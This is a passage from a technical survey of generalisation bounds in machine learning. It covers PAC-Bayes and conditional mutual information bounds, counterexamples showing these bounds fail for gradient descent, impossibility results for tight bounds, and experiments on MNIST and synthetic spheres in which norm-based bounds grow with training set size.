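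Another reviewer pointed out that practitioners often round their parameters to a finite grid before applying the bound. Rounding helps, as the 4.8% bound for 2^64 inputs and 1,000 examples shows. But a finer grid makes the bound worse without changing how well the learner performs, and classical bounds based on the VC dimension don't have this problem.

### A prior that sees a ghost sample

A data-dependent prior easily gets round the theorem. Suppose we have 1,000 examples and place a uniform prior over the first 500 inputs as candidate cut-offs. The learner returns the candidate with the fewest errors on the other 500 examples, and we evaluate the bound on those same 500. The KL divergence is ln 500, or 6.2 nats. Whatever the value of n, the bound is 3.2% if the chosen cut-off makes no errors and 4.0% if it makes one.

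Grünwald, Steinke and Zakynthinou (2021), in *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information*, avoid setting data aside. They imagine a second sample of m examples, called the ghost sample, and pair each of its examples with a training example. The prior may depend on all 2m examples, but not on which member of each pair was used for training. Audibert and Catoni introduced priors of this kind in the 2000s.

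The ordinary PAC-Bayes proof requires a prior independent of the training sample to swap the order of two averages. Here we hold the pairs fixed, so the only randomness is a fair coin flip for each pair that decides which member goes into the training set. The prior is independent of these flips, so we can still swap the averages. Averaging over the ghost sample then gives a bound on the true error.

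For cut-offs, the learner that picks the largest training input labelled −1 always returns one of the 2m inputs in the pairs. A uniform prior over those inputs gives a divergence of ln(2m), which is 7.6 nats for 1,000 examples, whatever the value of n. This extends to other classes through the VC dimension d, the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way. A class with VC dimension d can label 2m points in at most about (2m)^d ways. Grünwald and colleagues show that a suitable learner that minimises training error has a divergence of at most d ln(2m). This limit holds for every possible ghost sample, so computing it doesn't require a ghost sample.

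They also improve the rate. In noiseless problems and some noisy ones, the penalty is proportional to KL/m instead of √(KL/m), apart from a term of order 1/√m that does not involve the KL divergence. One such noisy problem is learning a threshold when each label is flipped with a fixed probability below 1/2. Standard PAC-Bayes bounds have the slower rate there because the training error stays above zero.

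The conditional bound has large constants. For noiseless thresholds, it bounds the average gap by 22% at 1,000 examples and 2.9% at 10,000. The version that holds with 95% probability falls below 50% only after more than a million examples, because of its 1/√m term. With the same confidence, the elementary argument for consistent learners gives a bound of 0.4% at 1,000 examples. The conditional bound shows that PAC-Bayes methods can prove that every class of finite VC dimension is learnable, but its numerical guarantees are poor.

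The conditional bound also covers deterministic learners without adding noise. Once the pairs are fixed, such a learner has at most 2^m possible outputs, so with a uniform prior over them the divergence is at most m ln 2, even if the weights are continuous. But this maximum, 0.69 nats per example, is too large to be useful. Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier reaches it, because the member of each pair used for training can be identified from the noise memorised in the weights. The conditional bound can also fail for gradient descent on other problems. The limit d ln(2m) is even larger than m ln 2 for overparameterised networks, because a network that can fit every labelling of its m training inputs has a VC dimension d of at least m.

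## Proofs for gradient descent and for bounds meant to hold everywhere

Conditional PAC-Bayes bounds work for thresholds, but they fail for gradient descent on some convex problems where it provably generalises. Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2022) proved this for both conditional and classical bounds in *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods*. They also proved that the usual remedy, adding Gaussian noise to the trained weights, does not prevent the failure.

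### Convex problems and the known rate

In stochastic convex optimisation, a learner chooses a weight vector w from a convex set, and the loss on each example is a convex function of w. As before, L_S(w) and L_D(w) are the average losses on the training set and on new data, but the gap is now L_D(w) − L_S(w). The convex, Lipschitz, bounded setting also requires that moving w by a distance t changes the loss by at most G·t, and that no allowed w is longer than R. It places no limit on the number of weights, d.

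Gradient descent takes T steps of size η to reduce L_S, and it returns to the nearest allowed point whenever a step leaves the allowed set. If T is of order m² and η is of order R/(G·m^(3/2)), the expected loss of the final weights exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most order GR/√m. This holds for every distribution and every d, and no algorithm has a better worst-case rate.

The proof of this rate relies on stability, meaning that replacing one training example barely changes the loss of the final weights. The resulting bound on the gap shrinks as m grows, but its constants are large. In the example below, it is about 98/√m, which falls below 1 only after about 9,500 examples.

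### Weights that reveal the training set

In Haghifam and colleagues' example, each training example z consists of d random bits, and w has length at most 1. The loss is

f(w, z) = Σ zᵢwᵢ² + λ Σ zᵢwᵢ + max(0, w₁, …, w_d),

where λ is a tiny positive number. This function is convex and satisfies the Lipschitz condition with G = 4. Gradient descent starts at zero and takes T = 2m² steps of size η = 1/(m√(5m)). The number of weights is d = 1.5·m²·2^m, which is so large that about 1.5m² bit positions are 0 in every training example. Haghifam and colleagues call these positions bad coordinates.

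The λ term pushes all the other weights slightly below zero. It has no effect on the bad coordinates during training, so their weights stay at zero until the gradient of the max term moves them to −η, one at a time. At the end, the weights are −η on the bad coordinates and almost zero everywhere else.

With m = 20, there are about 629 million weights, η is 0.005, and about 600 coordinates are bad. The training loss is almost zero. A new example has a 1 in about half of the bad coordinates, so its loss is about 300 × 0.005² = 0.0075. In general, the gap between training and test loss is about 0.15/m, so gradient descent generalises very well.

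But the bad coordinates can be identified from the weights. Even with the best prior, this adds an average of about 8,900 nats to the divergence, or 446 nats per example. In the conditional bound, the divergence is close to its maximum of 0.69 nats per example, because the bad coordinates identify which member of each pair is the training example. The training example is 0 in all 600 of them, while the probability that the other member is 0 in all of them is 2^(−600).

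### Why adding noise does not help

With Gaussian noise of width σ on every weight, the bound has the type A form, which is a penalty for the noisy weights plus the absolute changes the noise causes in L_D and L_S.

In this example, L_D(w) is about half the squared length of w. The noise has length σ√d, so it raises both losses by about σ²d/2. This increase is small only if σ is well below 1/√d, which is 0.00004 when m = 20. The weights on the bad coordinates are 125 times larger than 1/√d, so such noise is too small to mask them.

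The values below come from Haghifam and colleagues' formulas with m = 20, though their paper does not calculate the bound for a particular m. The penalty, GR√(8·KL/m), comes from their conditional bound on the average gap.

| Length of noise | Width σ | Penalty | Total change in the two losses | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.000004 | 9.4 | 0.01 | 9.4 |
| 1 | 0.00004 | 9.4 | 0.99 | 10.4 |
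| 25 | 0.001 | 9.4 | 0.99 | 10.4 |
| 250,000 | 10 | at most 0.02 | 0.99 | 1.0 |

The changes in loss stop growing at 0.99 because weights longer than 1 are scaled back to length 1. Once the noise is large enough to hide the training set, the noisy weights are a random vector. The bound never falls below about 0.99, although the true gap is 0.0075. The bound is vacuous because even a random vector of length 1 has a loss of only about 0.5. The classical bound is even worse at small σ, with a penalty of about 119.

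Collecting more data does not help, because d grows exponentially with m and the permitted noise shrinks further relative to η. Haghifam and colleagues' Theorem 9 states that, with a probability that does not depend on m, at every σ either the penalty or the change in loss is above a positive constant. Their constant is small because they already count noise of length 0.1 as wide, but the table shows that the bound is actually close to 1.

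Keeping the signs of the two changes leads to a tautology, as it did with the linear classifier. Under very wide noise, the changes sum to (0.0075 − 0.5) + (0.5 − 0) = 0.0075, which is the true gap, so Haghifam and colleagues reject the signed version.

### Why a better prior does not help

Haghifam and colleagues use the average posterior as the prior. Since this choice minimises the average divergence, no prior can bring the average below 8,900 nats. But a bound that holds with high probability depends on the divergence for a typical training set, and some other prior might make the divergence small for most sets and huge for a few. Haghifam and colleagues leave open whether such a prior exists.

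A counting argument rules this out for the classical bound in their example. Suppose the noise has length at most 1, so that the noisy weights identify the set of bad coordinates almost perfectly. The posterior's divergence from the prior can then be below about 2,700 nats only if the prior gives that set a probability of at least e^(−2,700), and a prior can do this for at most e^(2,700) sets. Any particular set of 400 or more bad coordinates arises with probability at most 2^(−8,000), or about e^(−5,545), so the training set has a negligible chance of producing one of the sets to which the prior gives enough probability. Whatever the prior, the divergence is therefore at least about 2,700 nats, or 135 per example, on practically every training set.

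The same argument applies to the conditional bound. With twenty pairs, there are about a million ways to select the training examples. A prior can give a probability above 1/50,000 to fewer than 50,000 of these selections, so for 95% of them the divergence is at least about 10 nats, or 0.5 per example.

### Other kinds of noise

With 100 training examples, the construction would need 2 × 10^34 weights, which is unrealistic. Haghifam and colleagues ask what the smallest sufficient number is, and note that the same noise method has given informative bounds for neural networks. Their theorem doesn't contradict those bounds because it concerns the worst convex problem, but it shows that the Gaussian noise method cannot explain in general why gradient descent generalises.

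The failure is also specific to noise of equal width in every direction. If we replace the trained weights with the zero vector, the KL divergence is zero and the two losses change by only 0.0075 in total. But proving that this change is small amounts to proving that the trained weights generalise, as with the noise-free surrogate for the linear classifier.

Some later bounds avoid adding noise in all d directions. *Slicing Mutual Information Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks* (2024) confines the weights to a random subspace, then extends the bound to weights that are only close to such a subspace. In a subspace of k dimensions, noise of width σ has length σ√k instead of σ√d, so it can be much wider before it raises the loss too much. The paper reports non-vacuous bounds for various networks. *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* (2025)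 applies projection and quantisation to the conditional framework.

Haghifam and colleagues also show that several refined information measures fail for gradient descent without noise. One measures only the information the losses reveal about the training set. In the counterexample for this measure, each example z has a single 1 among 2m² positions, and the loss is −w·z. The trained weights are non-zero exactly at the training examples' positions, so they reveal the training set completely.

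Gaussian noise does help in this case. The trained weights have a training loss of about −1/√m and an expected loss on new data close to zero. With very wide noise, both losses are nearly zero, so the penalty vanishes and the losses change by only about 1/√m in total. Since −w·z is a smooth function of w, this fits with Haghifam and colleagues' remark that it is still open whether Gaussian noise can fail for smooth losses.

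### No bound is tight for every distribution

Haghifam and colleagues let the prior depend on the data distribution, which a practitioner doesn't know. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) examines what can be calculated without knowing the distribution. It calls a bound uniformly tight if, for every learning algorithm and every distribution, the bound is close to the true error with high probability. For noiseless labels, such a bound exists if and only if some function of the training set S and the learned model h estimates the true error accurately in all these cases.

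They define overparameterisation by what algorithms can learn, not by the number of parameters. A collection of distributions is overparameterised if no algorithm has a high probability of reaching low error on a distribution drawn at random from it. A class whose VC dimension is much larger than m always contains such a collection.

Their Theorem 2 states that if the VC dimension v is at least 2m, every estimator sometimes misses the true error by about (v − m)/(4v), which is at least 1/8. To see why, take 120,000 images with random two-class labels, and draw 60,000 training examples from them with replacement. Compare two learners:

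- One happens to favour the true labelling and outputs it whenever it fits the training set, so its error is zero.
- The other picks at random among all labellings that fit the training set. About 61% of the images are not in the sample, and it mislabels half of those, so its error is about 30%.

Given the training set, every labelling that fits it is equally likely to be the true one. The pair (S, h) therefore has the same distribution for both learners, so no function of S and h can distinguish them. An estimate of 15% would be wrong by 15 percentage points for each.

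Gastpar and colleagues apply the theorem to PAC-Bayes bounds with a fixed prior, and to VC, Rademacher, margin and sharpness bounds. A uniform prior over the 2^120,000 labellings gives a divergence of 1.39 nats per example and an error bound of 75% for both learners. A prior concentrated on the true labelling would give a tight bound for the learner with zero error, but choosing that prior requires already knowing the true labelling.

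Gastpar and colleagues conclude that Dziugaite and Roy's 2017 bound for digit classifiers cannot be tight for roughly half of all pairs of algorithm and distribution. Its success on real digits must depend on unstated assumptions, for instance that training finds a flat minimum near the starting weights. However, this count includes every possible labelling, and almost all labellings are effectively random. A bound could be loose on nearly all of them and still be tight on the tasks people care about. They acknowledge that one may reasonably not require a bound to be tight for every pair.

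### Knowing the algorithm is not enough

Gastpar and colleagues prove that for many algorithms that learn some tasks well, even complete knowledge of the algorithm is not enough to guarantee an accurate estimate of the model's error on new data. Such knowledge can help in other cases. If an algorithm ignores the data and always outputs the same model, for example, the training error is already an accurate estimate.

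The main example uses linear functions in arithmetic modulo a prime. If the prime is 11, each input is a random string of whole numbers from 0 to 10, and its label is a weighted sum of those numbers modulo 11. Two different sets of weights give different labels on exactly 10/11 of all inputs, so the true error of any learned set of weights is either zero or about 91%.

Suppose there are 20 training examples and only the first 21 weights can be non-zero. The first weight is either 0 or 1, and the other 20 are random. The learner assumes that the first weight is 0 and solves 20 equations for the other 20 weights. With probability 90%, these equations have exactly one solution, and the learner fits every training example whether the first weight is really 0 or 1. If it is 0, the solution is correct and the true error is zero, but if it is 1, the true error is 91%.

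Whenever there is one solution, the labels are uniformly random in both cases, so the training set gives no information about which case applies. Any estimate is wrong by at least 45 percentage points in one of them. If both cases are equally likely, this happens at least 45% of the time. Gastpar and colleagues' general theorem for linear functions guarantees 40% for primes above 10. For the prime 2, where the functions are parities of bits, a separate theorem guarantees a 14% chance of an error of at least 25 points.

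With a uniform prior over the 11^20 functions that the learner may output, the divergence is ln 11 nats per example, and the kl form of the PAC-Bayes bound gives an error bound of about 91%. Any valid bound computed from the training set must be about this large, so the problem is not specific to PAC-Bayes. If such a bound holds with 95% confidence when the first weight is 1, it is at least 91% on about 85% of training sets, and those sets are just as common when the first weight is 0. Two extra labelled examples would almost settle whether the learned function is correct, because a wrong function gets both right with probability 1/121.

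The general theorem applies when no algorithm can bring its error below α across a whole collection of distributions, but a particular algorithm has an error of at most ε on one part of the collection. Every estimator is then off by at least (α − ε)/2 from that algorithm's true error on a share of cases, which depends on how similar training sets from that part look to training sets from the rest. The theorem shows only that algorithm-dependent bounds cannot be tight for every distribution, although *PAC-Chernoff Bounds* (2023) summarises it as a proof that they are vacuous.

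The theorem has some relevance to neural networks, since they can represent parities and some architectures provably learn subsets of the parities by stochastic gradient descent. It does not cover bounds that use assumptions about the distribution, including PAC-Bayes bounds with distribution-dependent priors. These bounds can be tight, but Gastpar and colleagues object that those that are tight in practice do not show which property of the algorithm and the data made learning succeed. They consider such a bound about as useful as a validation set.

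### Which algorithms have tight bounds

In a follow-up paper, *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute the problem to instability. They consider algorithms that favour a certain set of functions and output a member of it whenever one fits the data. If the set has about 2^m members, and any two disagree on about half of all inputs, then for some collection of distributions every estimator of the true error is off by nearly 1/4 or more at least 16% of the time.

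Another of their theorems shows that every class with a large enough VC dimension v contains a set of functions that causes this problem if m is at most √v/10. For 60,000 examples, this requires v to be at least 360 billion. Whether the result extends to m between √v and v is still an open question.

They also prove that if removing several training examples hardly changes an algorithm's loss, a tight bound exists for it. Stability also gives gradient descent its known rate on convex problems, where the PAC-Bayes bounds fail. The theorem does not establish that the tight bound has a PAC-Bayes form.

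Gastpar and colleagues also relate tight bounds to the conditional variance of the loss. We draw a distribution from the collection and then a training set from that distribution. The conditional variance measures how much the algorithm's true error still varies once we know the training set. In the linear example, the true error is 0 or 91% with equal probability, a standard deviation of 45 points. *Generalization Bounds via Vector-Valued $L_p$ Correlation $V_\alpha$* (2026) describes low conditional variance as both necessary and sufficient for a tight bound. This nearly restates the problem, since the conditional variance is the mean squared error of the best possible estimate of the true error from the training set. In their presentation of the work, Gastpar and colleagues still list as open whether a single quantity is both necessary and sufficient.

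Using stability in practice requires establishing it for a particular algorithm. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) does this with formal verification, computing a region that provably contains all the weights training could reach. Stability on one dataset does not by itself bound the expected generalisation gap, so the paper adds a concentration inequality to connect the two. The method needs a constant number of training runs, but it gives a non-vacuous bound only if the verified region is bounded.

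## Experiments on trained networks: bounds that grow with more data

Theorists designed the learning problems in the previous sections to make bounds fail. In 2019 Nagarajan and Kolter also trained ordinary networks on handwritten digits and calculated published bounds for them. Researchers already knew that these bounds were far too large, but Nagarajan and Kolter found that they also grew with the number of training examples, even though the networks made fewer errors.

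### A PAC-Bayes bound built from weight norms

*A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro, 2017) gives one of the bounds. This bound is a type B conversion, so the margin has to absorb the noise that the posterior adds to the weights.

The bound measures the size of a weight matrix W in two ways. The spectral norm ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector, and the Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Take a ReLU network h with L layers, at most N units per layer and inputs of length at most B. With probability at least 1 − δ,

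e(h) ≤ ê_γ(h) + O(√( [B²L²N ln(LN) · Π‖Wᵢ‖² · Σ(‖Wᵢ‖_F²/‖Wᵢ‖²) + ln(Lm/δ)] / (γ²m) )).

Here ê_γ(h) is the share of training examples with a margin below γ, the product and the sum run over the layers, and the O notation omits a constant factor.

The proof works out how much Gaussian noise the weights can take before an output moves by γ/4. Let Uᵢ be the noise added to layer i. If every ‖Uᵢ‖ is at most ‖Wᵢ‖/L, the output at any allowed input shifts by at most

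2.72 · B · Π‖Wᵢ‖ · Σ(‖Uᵢ‖/‖Wᵢ‖).

Noise of width σ in every entry of an N × N matrix has a spectral norm of about σ√N, apart from a logarithmic factor. We can also rescale the layers of a ReLU network so that they all have the same spectral norm β, without changing the output. The proof then sets

σ = γ / (42 · L · B · β^(L−1) · √(N ln(4LN))).

With this width, at least half of the noise draws change every output by at most γ/4, and the proof discards the rest. The prior is a Gaussian of the same width centred at zero, so the KL divergence is Σ‖Wᵢ‖_F²/(2σ²). Substituting σ gives the bound.

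The constants alone make the bound vacuous for networks of ordinary size. Suppose L = 5 and N = 1,024. The product B·Π‖Wᵢ‖ must be at least γ/2, since otherwise no training point could reach the margin γ. The sum of norm ratios is at least 5. Even if both take their smallest values, the KL divergence is about 280 million nats, or 4,700 per example for 60,000 examples. The bound would fall below 1 only with about 4.5 billion examples. Neyshabur and colleagues note that Dziugaite and Roy's numerical bound is much tighter.

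A better proof might improve a bound's constants, but it could not change how the norms vary with the training set size m. Nagarajan and Kolter therefore considered a bound's growth with m more worrying than its size at any one m.

### Growth on MNIST

Nagarajan and Kolter trained five-layer networks of width 1,024 on MNIST, a dataset with 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. They used stochastic gradient descent with a batch size of 1, so the weights changed after every image. They stopped training when 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10, which made runs with different training set sizes m comparable.

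They evaluated a version of the bound that measures distance from the random starting weights Zᵢ, as if the prior were centred there:

(B·L·√N / (γ√m)) · Π‖Wᵢ‖ · √(Σ ‖Wᵢ − Zᵢ‖_F²/‖Wᵢ‖²).

The table breaks down the bound's growth by factor. The estimate of relative distance assumes that the spectral norm grows equally in all five layers, but the first layer depended most strongly on m.

| Quantity | Growth with m | Effect of 16 times more data |
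|---|---|---|
| 1/√m | m^(−0.5) | divided by 4 |
| Product of spectral norms | about m | multiplied by 16 |
| Distance relative to spectral norms | about m^0.2 | multiplied by 1.7 |
| Bound, from these factors | about m^0.7 | multiplied by 7 |
| Bound, as measured | m^0.68 | multiplied by 6.6 |
| Test error | m^(−0.43) | multiplied by 0.3 |

The distance from the starting weights grew at least as fast as m^0.4. A related bound by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, which uses a different matrix norm for the distance, grew in the same way. The classical bound of order LN/√m, based on the VC dimension, does shrink with more data, although it is about 21 for this network at m = 60,000 and so is useless as a guarantee. Replacing the parameter count with norms had introduced a new dependence on m.

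In the PAC-Bayes derivation, most of the growth comes from the worst-case limit on how far noise can move the output. The squared distance grows only as m^0.8, so at a fixed noise width σ the KL divergence per example would fall slowly, as m^(−0.2). But the limit makes the permitted σ proportional to 1/β^(L−1), which shrinks as m^(−0.8) if β grows as m^0.2. A real network may tolerate much wider noise than this, so the measured growth is evidence of a weakness in this derivation, not in the PAC-Bayes inequality. Even at a fixed noise width, however, the divergence per example would fall more slowly than the test error.

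The distance would still grow even if the prior had a better centre. Nagarajan and Kolter trained pairs of networks from the same starting weights on independent datasets, and the distance between the two trained networks also grew with m. The average squared distance between two such networks is twice their average squared distance from the mean of all possible trained networks, which is the best centre for a Gaussian prior.

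Much of this movement has little to do with what the network has learned. When a network was trained twice on the same images in a different order, the distance between the two sets of weights grew just as fast. Networks tested on the straight line between weights learned from two independent datasets all had the same test error as the endpoints. The bound therefore grows with distances that make no difference to accuracy on new images.

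### Batch size and other settings

The bound is inversely proportional to γ, so a γ that increases with m slows the bound's growth. With γ set to the median training margin, which grows as m^0.2, the bound still grew as m^0.48. This choice also counts half of the training images as errors, so the guaranteed test error can be no lower than about 50%.

| Setting | Growth of the bounds |
|---|---|
| Width 128, batch size 1 | m^0.94 |
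| Width 1,024, batch size 1 | m^0.68 |
| Width 2,000, batch size 1 | m^0.79 |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | m^(−0.066) at best |
| Batch size 32 | m^(−0.23) |

With a batch size of 32, the bounds did fall as m grew, but test error fell about twice as fast on a logarithmic scale, as m^(−0.44). At a fixed training set size of m = 16,384, moving from small to large batches reduced the bounds by roughly a factor of 100. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that this is because larger batches make the weight updates less noisy. Test error rose slightly over the same change, so the bounds rank batch sizes in the wrong order.

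The growth also occurred with a squared loss, which has a finite optimum, whereas the cross-entropy loss pushes weights towards infinity if training never stops. With the squared loss, the distance grew as m^0.35 and the product of spectral norms as about m^0.32. Substituting these rates into the formula, again assuming equal growth across layers and a constant margin, gives a bound that rises very slowly, as about m^0.1.

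Pseudo-overfitting does not explain the growth in the bounds either. The difference between average margins on training and test images fell as m^(−0.33) and was well below 10 for large m, so a margin-based bound could in principle have decreased too.

In the linear example, Nagarajan and Kolter chose the data distribution so that growing weights would cancel the benefit of more data. On MNIST, the same pattern arises from real images and a common training method. However, the experiment tests only a few bounds. Showing that every uniform convergence bound fails on MNIST would require a second dataset that is as likely as the training set but that the network misclassifies. Nobody knows the distribution of handwritten digits well enough to construct one with certainty.

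### Two spheres

Nagarajan and Kolter therefore used a simple distribution for which they could construct such a dataset. The inputs have 1,000 dimensions. One class is uniform over a sphere of radius 1, and the other is uniform over a sphere of radius 1.1 with the same centre. They trained a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units on training sets of about 4,000 to 65,000 points, with a batch size of 64 and the same stopping rule as before. Unlike in the linear example, the distribution stays the same as m grows, and no coordinate is pure noise.

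Test error fell as m^(−0.5), where m is the number of training points. A second dataset, S′, was built by moving every training point straight outwards or inwards onto the other sphere and switching its label. Since both classes are uniform over their spheres, S′ is as likely a dataset as the original. The network misclassified every point of S′, even with 65,000 training points, although nothing in training had pushed it to do so.

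Two-dimensional slices through the input space show how this can happen. Near a training point, the boundary between the classes bulges away from the point and past the other sphere, so the point's projection onto that sphere falls on the wrong side. In slices through random test points, the boundary is irregular but mostly stays between the spheres. The bulges hardly affect test error because a training point is only 0.1 from its projection, while in 1,000 dimensions a new point is almost always at least 1.3 from every training point.

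The argument from the linear classifier then applies to the trained network, except that the failure on S′ is observed rather than proved. The lower limit for type B conversions also applies, so no type B bound, including the spectral-norm bound, can guarantee an error below 50% for these networks.

Researchers had already used these spheres to study adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. Nagarajan explains that such examples are not enough for this proof. An attacker can search for an arbitrary change to a random test point, but the proof needs a whole dataset that corresponds to the training set and has the same distribution.

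From these results Nagarajan and Kolter conjectured that gradient descent generally finds a fit that is simple at a large scale but irregular at a small scale. Very wide networks behave approximately like linear classifiers on many fixed features. In such a classifier, one part of the weights would produce a simple boundary and determine the output on most new inputs. Another part would hold meaningless signals from the training set and affect the output only in small regions near the training points. They suggested that bounds for compressed or randomised networks might succeed by suppressing this second part, but did not test the idea.

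### A larger output bias removes the effect

The failure on the spheres depends on their radii. Nagarajan and Kolter reported that when the outer sphere has radius 2, the network classifies both new points and S′ perfectly. They argued informally that the boundary might still be irregular, but not enough to reach spheres so far apart. One could then place two closer spheres within the irregularities, and a bound computed without knowledge of the distribution would have to cover that case too.

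Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021), in *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, found an exact explanation for infinitely wide ReLU networks trained with a squared loss. They assumed that the only bias is the one added at the output. Along any ray from the centre, the output of such a network is then a straight line in the radius r:

f(r) = g + s·r.

The value g at the centre is the same for every ray, but the slope s varies with direction. Training fits the output to +1 at inner training points and −1 at outer ones.

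With radii 1 and 1.11 and g = 8, the output along a ray through an inner training point has slope −7, so at the outer sphere it is 8 − 7 × 1.11 = 0.23, which is positive and therefore the wrong class. Along a ray through an outer training point, the slope is −8.11 and the output at the inner sphere is −0.11, which is also wrong. If a fresh ray has a slope halfway between the two, about −7.55, its outputs are 0.45 at the inner sphere and −0.39 at the outer one, both correct. Fitting the training labels exactly changes the slope along the training points' rays just enough to misclassify their projections onto the other sphere.

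The classifier gets the projections of outer training points right once g exceeds 9.1, and all of S′ right once g exceeds 10.1. Bachmann and colleagues show that it must get either none of S′, one class of it or all of it right. In their simulations in 100 dimensions, accuracy jumped between these three levels at the predicted sample sizes. For these radii, g rises towards about 19 as m grows, so enough data removes the effect. For radii 1 and 2, the thresholds are only 1 and 2, which fits the perfect accuracy that Nagarajan and Kolter saw with those radii.

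A larger output bias at initialisation also raises g. In the simulations, it made the network classify S′ perfectly without extra data and improved accuracy on new points. The larger bias also worked for a finite network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Bachmann and colleagues conclude that the failure occurs because only the radius determines the class in this data, while the networks rely mainly on direction. They think it reveals no deeper problem with neural networks and does not carry over directly to other datasets.

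This is a good reason not to treat the spheres as typical. But if a network classifies S′ correctly, that shows only that this particular proof of failure does not apply to it. Its bound could still be uninformative, and the reply does not address the growth on MNIST. Bachmann and colleagues also tried to split the network into a clean part and a noisy part, following the conjecture. The clean part fitted the training and test data perfectly but still failed on S′ at small sample sizes. This is evidence against the most natural way of splitting the network, though another might work.

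### Later tests of width, optimiser and label noise

The spectral-norm bound also depends on the width of the network, through the factor √N that comes from adding noise to every weight. Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, replaced it with a logarithmic dependence for networks with one hidden layer. Their bound uses Rademacher complexity instead of PAC-Bayes. For a single output, its main term is

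Σ |vⱼ| · ‖wⱼ − wⱼ⁰‖,

where wⱼ and wⱼ⁰ are the trained and starting weights into hidden unit j and vⱼ is its output weight. This sum charges for a unit's movement only in proportion to the unit's influence on the output. If all output weights equal 1/√N and a single unit moves, the sum is √N times smaller than the product of Frobenius norms in earlier bounds.

Lei and Xie compared bounds on networks with 64 to 262,144 hidden units trained to distinguish the digits 1 and 7. They also ran a similar task with photographs of aeroplanes and cars. The largest digit network had about 268 million weights for 13,007 images. Their bound stayed below 1, which is unusual, since *Bound to Disagree* (2026) describes norm-based bounds as generally vacuous and sometimes negatively correlated with generalisation. But a bound below 1 is a weak standard for two classes, because random guessing has an expected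 error of only 0.5. They varied the width but not the number of images, so the comparison does not test whether the bound falls with more data. They stopped training at a training error of 0.1 or after a set number of passes through the data, which is much looser than requiring a margin of 10 on 99% of the images.

Whether a norm rises or falls with m can depend on small details of training. In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, on 100 to 50,000 pictures of clothing. They tracked the path norm, which combines the weights along every path from input to output. With stochastic gradient descent and momentum, the norm started near 100,000 and fell faster than the test error as m grew. With the Adam optimiser at the same learning rate, it was about a million times smaller and showed no steady trend. When Adam's learning rate was reduced tenfold, the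 norm started above 100,000 and fell by four orders of magnitude. Test error barely differed between the three cases.

So norms do not always grow with m, and a falling norm does not show that a bound explains why the network generalises. Zhang and Louis also prove that in networks with normalisation layers, two training schedules can produce the same predictions at every step while the weights in one become far larger. Any measure that depends on the raw size of the weights then differs greatly between the two networks, even though they compute the same classifier.

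They found that a standard PAC-Bayes measure based on noise in the weights was less sensitive to the optimiser, but it gave nearly the same values for digits, clothing and colour photographs, even though test errors on the three differed widely. Several measures of this type also did not change when the researchers replaced some of the labels with random ones.

In response to the growth on MNIST, *Generalization bounds for deep learning* made correct scaling with m one of seven requirements for any theory of generalisation. Its own bound did better than those that grew. It depends on the probability that randomly drawn weights fit all the training labels, so it involves no norm of the trained weights. In more than 1,000 experiments with 19 architectures and five image datasets, the bound followed the fall in test error as m grew and was higher for harder datasets. Zhang and Louis found the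 same for ResNet-50, where the bound also rose steadily with label noise.

The calculation replaces the network with an infinitely wide approximation and leaves out the optimiser. Zhang and Louis acknowledge that it therefore cannot capture how training changes a network's internal features.

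## Bounds that are not vacuous, and how they were computed

The noise width in the spectral-norm bound comes from a worst-case limit on how far noise could move the output. In 2017 Dziugaite and Roy instead searched numerically for noise that a particular trained network tolerates. They obtained error bounds of 16% to 22% for randomised networks that misclassify about 3% of new digits.

The table compares this result with more recent ones. *Bound to Disagree* reports bounds for MNIST and for CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs in ten classes. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) bounds the accuracy of fine-tuned language models. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) bounds the error of a prompt, the written instruction given to a language model.

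| Source | Predictor covered | Prior | Bound on error | Held-out error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy | Randomised network, two-class MNIST | Gaussian around the random starting weights | 16–22% | 3.2–3.5% |
| *Bound to Disagree* | Randomised network, MNIST | Trained on 20% of the data | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| *Bound to Disagree* | Randomised network, CIFAR-10 | Trained on 60–70% of the data | 14.0% | 11.3% |
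| *Bound to Disagree* | Compressed network, MNIST | Code length, after training on 20% of the data | 2.5% | 0.9% |
| *Bound to Disagree* | Compressed network, CIFAR-10 | Code length, after training on 50% of the data | 20.2% | 15.0% |
| *Bound to Disagree* | Original network, MNIST | As for the two MNIST surrogates above | 3.5–4.8% | 0.5% |
| *Bound to Disagree* | Original network, CIFAR-10 | As for the two CIFAR-10 surrogates above | 28–35% | 5.8% |
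| Zhu and colleagues | Compressed language model | Code length of the fine-tuning update | 6–11 points above training error | – |
| Madras and colleagues | One fixed prompt | A language model's probability for the prompt | 46.8% | 11.2% |

All of these bounds are better than guessing, but *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be* (2026) notes that the best bounds for neural networks are still much weaker than estimates from a train/test split. Only two rows cover an ordinary network exactly as trained, and those bounds need extra unlabelled images.

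### Searching for noise that the network tolerates

Langford and Caruana had computed PAC-Bayes bounds in 2001 for networks with two hidden units. They changed one weight at a time to see how far it could move before the training error rose by about 1%, and used the answers to set the noise widths. This doesn't work for a large network, where changing one weight often has no visible effect but changing all of them does. Dziugaite and Roy used gradient descent to find all the widths together:

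1. Train a network in the usual way on 55,000 images to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Keep the random starting weights as well as the trained ones.
2. As the prior, take a Gaussian centred on the starting weights with the same variance λ in every direction.
3. As the posterior, take a Gaussian centred on the trained weights with a separate variance for each weight.
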